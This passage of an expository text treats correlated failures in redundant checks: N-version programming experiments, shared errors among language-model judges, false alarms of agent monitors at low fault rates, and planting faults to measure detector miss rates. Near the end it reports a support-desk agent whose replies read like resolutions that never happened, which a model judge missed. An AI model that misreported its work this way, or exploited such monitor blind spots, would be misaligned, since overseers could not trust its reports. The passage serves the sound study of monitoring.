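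### Two checks with a common cause

The same problem arises when two different checks share a weakness. Suppose each of them misses a share *m* of the faults. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same faults. Then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1², or 1%. A correlation of 0.5 between the misses adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, for a total of 5.5%. The second check then catches only 45% of the faults that got past the first, instead of 90%. An independent check that missed 55% of all faults would be just as useful as a second check.

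When two checks tend to miss the same faults, the share that both miss grows by a larger factor if the checks are good. If each misses only 1% of faults, a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 raises the share that both miss about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Adding a second good check may therefore help less than designers expect, and they can't tell how large *ρ* is from the design alone.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

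In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately to avoid a common cause of failure. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million.

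Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times per million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities often failed on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

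Voting in groups of three programs still cut the average failure rate from about 700 to about 40 in a million, according to figures the researchers published later. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent the method and later led work on the taxonomy of faults and failures, disputed the experiment along with three former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics described a "casual programming process" and considered 200 acceptance tests too few. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

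Knight and Leveson reply that two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input, so identical faults are the wrong thing to count. The critics' study had not reported how often its programs failed together. A NASA team that included one of the critics later collected such data from 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

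This evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of whether failures are independent, although they wrote the account of the dispute themselves. They had no evidence on whether a stricter method would reduce the shared failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than this would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

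*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

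Majority votes among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. The groups of three that still failed did so on 416 tests on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that voting removed the unusual faults but not the shared one.

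### Shared errors among language models

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

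The overlap was larger still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the same falsehood, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Either way, shared errors make a majority vote less accurate. The vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

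Voting works somewhat better on computer code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and that figure fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

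Companies also use several models as judges and treat their agreement as evidence. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

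Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors are debatable. But in a different test, where the nine judges chose the better of two responses, they were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

More recent models are more accurate but not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than in the worked example above. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their three votes provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

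Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for judges that all came from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote counts weak and strong judges equally. A mixed group of eleven counted as 3.8 votes under the formula, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The formula measures only how much the errors overlap, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

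Models' forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but such events also raise the correlation between human forecasters.

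### False alarms when faults are rare

If 5% of a robot's actions failed, about two-thirds of the alarms from the robot monitor Guardian would be false, and the share grows as faults become rarer. In the SilentGuard experiments, a model judge that saw the results of the test queries flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. In 10,000 runs it would produce:

| Share of runs with a fault | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
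|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,120 | 695 | 86% |
| 10% | 824 | 1,251 | 40% |
| 1% | 82 | 1,376 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,389 | 0.6% |

When 1% of runs are faulty, there are 99 clean runs for every faulty one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones. For half of a judge's alarms to be correct at that fault rate, it could flag no more than 0.8% of clean runs. Benchmarks often contain many faults, so a judge that looks reliable there can still raise too many false alarms in service.

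Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many clean runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a judge that raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained a fault, all of the judge's alarms would be correct at the observed rate of 0%, but only 55% would be correct at 3.6%.

An imprecise detector can still serve as a filter. At a fault rate of 1%, the judge from the SilentGuard experiments flags 1,458 of 10,000 runs, and a slower check against an independent reference could then examine only those. This avoids 85% of the slower checks but misses 18 of the 100 faults. A second model judge would work poorly as the second step if it raised the same false alarms as the first.

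### Planting known faults

These calculations require the detector's miss rate. To measure it, testers must know where the faults are, so one solution is to plant some. Laboratories that test drugs for sterility add small, known numbers of microbes to their nutrient medium, both with and without the drug. If the microbes do not grow, either the medium is poor or the drug suppresses them, and a clean result is weak evidence that the drug is sterile. Planted faults can also reveal the conditions in which a detector fails. The camera on one pipetting robot detected some short doses of coloured dye but none of water.

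Programmers have used the same idea, called *mutation testing*, for about 50 years. They make one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and run its tests. If the tests still pass, they would also miss that mistake if a programmer made it by accident.

Mohammadi applied this to model judges by simulating a customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then changed one step, for example so that the desk issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs of six types and 100 clean ones.

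A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of four types, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. These faults had not changed the reply, so the judge received the same text in both cases and could not detect them. Without the clean runs, its flags would have looked like partial success. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

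That judge was much worse at detecting invented promises in the final reply. It caught an apology with a made-up voucher all eight times, but caught the other three invented promises in only one of 42 cases. Running it three times and taking a majority vote tripled the time without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three runs missed 32 of those 42.

High scores on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. When Mohammadi repeated the test, the judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases where the agent had stopped too early. A language model then ran the support desk, and the judge caught only six of the 13 failures that a rule-based checker found, all early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution, which never happened in the planted cases.

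The difference matters if someone uses the score to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the judge finds 44 early stops in a month of real work. The total would be about 50 if the judge catches 88% of early stops, as it did with planted ones, but about 95 if it catches six in 13. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate the lower rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 75%, but they are enough to cast doubt on the 88% figure.

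People who plant faults usually choose them from the known hazards that guided the detector's design, so the test and the detector can share a blind spot. Having someone else write the faults reduces this overlap, and the rules learned by Outcome Monitors did worse on such faults. But outsiders can only plant faults they have thought of. Throughout 2025, an infant formula laboratory could have spiked samples with *Cronobacter* every week and found it every time without learning whether it could detect cereulide, a toxin nobody had a reason to add.
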